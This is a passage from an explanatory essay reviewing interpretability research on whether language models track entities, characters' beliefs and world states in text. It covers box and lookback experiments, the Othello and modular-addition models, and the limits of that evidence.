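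These models seem to store the individual facts in a text and work out the resulting situation only when a question requires it. People usually seem to update a mental model of the situation as they read, but working it out later doesn't necessarily mean understanding less. However, a model that works out each answer separately may give answers that don't describe one consistent situation.

Tang's group found a mistake of this kind. The signal that made a model leave out a removed object was attached to the object's name, not to the object and its box together. They predicted that a model told to remove a pill from one box would also leave out a pill in another. They tested this prediction and two similar cases.

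| Case | Object wrongly left out: CodeLlama 13B | Object wrongly left out: Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text says to remove the hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The first case is a little unfair, because a reasonable reader might think the instruction named the wrong box. The other two have clear answers. When the researchers erased the signal in cases where CodeLlama had failed, the missing object came back in 73 percent of the two-pill cases but only 24 percent of the peach cases. The peach figure is lower, probably because the model also has to work out which instruction came last.

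Despite these failures, models can be good at keeping track of things. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested people and models on more natural stories. Both did worse as the situations became more complex, but large enough models were more accurate than people. These results are about behavior, so they don't show whether the larger models keep a running record or also wait for the question.

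### Tracking what characters believe

A reader also has to keep track of what each character knows. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies this mainly in Llama 3 70B, using stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills one with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. Neither sees what the other does, so the model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in her container, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in Carla's.

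The researchers wrote a second story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink in that story. They then copied the activations for the final token from the second story into the model's run on the first. The effect depended on the layer:

- After layer 56 of 80, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases. By that stage, the activations contained the answer itself.
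- Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", which was not the right answer to the question in either story.

The second result suggests that the middle layers encode something like "the drink mentioned first", which the model then looks up in the story it is processing. If they had encoded the word "tea" instead, the model would have answered "tea".

The story could also say whether one character could see the other. Prakash and colleagues took the activations for a sentence saying that Bob could see Carla and used them to replace those for a sentence saying that he couldn't. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink when they did this between layers 10 and 23. They also ran the experiments on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B.

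This is strong evidence that the models had a systematic way of answering these questions. But the stories all follow one pattern, and the researchers used only stories whose questions the models had answered correctly, so the results do little to explain the models' mistakes.

Other research suggests that models represent people's beliefs less reliably than facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study by Zhu and others, who used probes on two models with 7 billion weights to detect separately what a character believed and what was true. Changing the activations also changed the models' performance on questions about beliefs. Bortoletto and others found that representations of other people's beliefs were sensitive to changes in wording that should make no difference, while representations of facts were fairly stable. This fits the results of Rivière and colleagues, whose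 best model was better at identifying where an object was than where a mistaken person would look for it.

### Relying on the right parts of the text

It is easier to recognise a good method if one has decided beforehand what it should look like. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, proposed that a system has human-level competence at a task if it

- performs the task correctly
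- relies mainly on information that a competent speaker would also find relevant
- keeps doing so when the material changes in ways that wouldn't trouble such a speaker.

They then set out the reasoning that particular questions require. To say which of two films came out earlier, for instance, a reader has to interpret the question, find both release dates and pick the smaller number. Changing "earlier" to "later" in the question should change the answer.

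Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested five models from the BERT family. The best, RoBERTa-large, had an F1 score of 99.4 on the original comparison questions and 98.9 after the researchers replaced the comparing word with its opposite. But when the opposite was a word that didn't appear in the training questions, the score fell to 77.2. The model had apparently learned to handle particular words without fully learning what comparison is.

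The model did worse on questions that required working out whom a pronoun refers to. When the researchers added to each passage a sentence that changed the right answer, the model's score fell from 92.0 to 70.7, and the score of the smaller BERT-base fell from 82.5 to 39.2.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also measured how much each word in the input contributed to an answer. One method, occlusion, hides a word and records how the model's prediction changes. Another, integrated gradients, calculates how sensitive the prediction is to each word. If a model compares dates properly, words such as "earlier" should matter more than irrelevant ones. They scored how well these measurements agreed with the results of changing the questions. On comparison questions, the smallest model scored 86.3 percent with integrated gradients and 16.3 percent with occlusion, while RoBERTa-large scored 33.8 and 67.0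 percent. Two respectable methods ranked these two models in opposite orders, so a picture of which words influenced an answer is weak evidence by itself.

### Three kinds of understanding

Unlike Ray Choudhury's group, which started from particular questions, Beckmann and Queloz start from the general idea that understanding means grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, which build on one another.

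| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State-of-the-world | Facts about how things are, including how they change | The board in a model trained on Othello moves |
| Principled | Many facts, through the rule behind them | Addition in a model trained on sums |

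Templeton and others (2024) found a pattern of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or a text that mentioned it, in many languages. The pattern was strongest only for that bridge, so it did not simply stand for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers raised the pattern's strength to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

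The Othello model learned only from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. One move in Othello can turn over many discs, so the list doesn't directly show who holds which square. Researchers first trained linear probes to label discs as black or white, and the probes failed to recover the board. The probes succeeded almost perfectly when Nanda and colleagues trained them to label discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. When researchers changed the model's representation of a disc, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the changed board.

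The third model learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. It first memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through those examples, it began to get nearly all new sums right. Researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by rotating around a circle. Beckmann and Queloz regard this as principled understanding because one procedure had replaced many memorised facts.

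The Othello board is the closest of these to a situation model, because it represents the current state of the game and changes with each move. But it has only 64 squares with three possible states each, and no move is hidden. A story can leave out most of what matters, as the one about Marta leaves out where the boots were.

### Sound methods alongside shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work at the same time, some general and some shallow, and they don't conclude that models generally understand what they process. To add 36 and 59, for example, a Claude 3.5 model estimated that the sum was around 92, separately computed that it ended in 5, and combined these results to get 95. The Othello model also used rules that applied only to particular squares, and it seemed to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game.

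Sometimes a shortcut overrides a sound method. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on a model that had a mechanism for checking whether an argument was logically valid. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than one that apples are fruits, because the plausibility of the statements influenced it. So even if researchers find a sound mechanism in a model, that mechanism may not have determined a particular answer.

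People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can notice and override them, and look for a few principles that explain many things. Language models seem to have much less central control of this kind.

Using a passage and remembering facts seem to depend partly on different weights. Merullo and others removed parts of a model's weights that mattered only for a few specific inputs. The model became much worse at reciting texts and answering questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason and to answer questions from a text it had been given.

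### How far the evidence goes

Most evidence about mechanisms comes from small models and simple tasks, partly because researchers need access to the weights. Llama 3.1 405B isn't small, but the stories it received were very simple. Developers can study their own leading models, but outsiders then have difficulty repeating the work. In the box experiments, models also had to answer at once, without writing out their reasoning. Tang and colleagues suggest that such reasoning helps by breaking the task up, so their findings may not apply to a model that reasons first.

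Beckmann and Queloz discuss the objection that detecting a representation inside a model doesn't show understanding, since someone could detect jet streams in the calculations of a climate model that doesn't understand them. They reply that the Othello model's representation is simple to read, seems to be arranged somewhat like the board, and affects the model's moves. The last point is the most convincing, because the first two could be true of information that the model never uses. Negative results can also mislead, as the early failure to find black and white discs shows. Tang's group found no running record of the boxes, but the models may store one in a form that linear probes can't detect.

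We also need a theory of understanding to decide what any of these mechanisms would prove. A pocket calculator follows a general rule for addition, but few people would say it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the model learned its rule by itself, but that won't satisfy someone who thinks understanding requires more than a general procedure. Searle, for example, could accept every result here and still deny that the models understand anything.

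If comprehension requires a situation model, one way to test for it would be to find the activations that encode where the boots were and change them from "under the shelf" to "out in the yard". A language model that has a situation model should then answer that the boots stayed clean, that Marta had no leather to scrape and that lighting the stove did nothing to dry them. The Othello experiments come closest to this, since changing one disc can affect which moves are legal elsewhere on the board. The experiments on stories and boxes mostly changed one thing and checked one answer, so they don't show whether a model's other answers would change to match.
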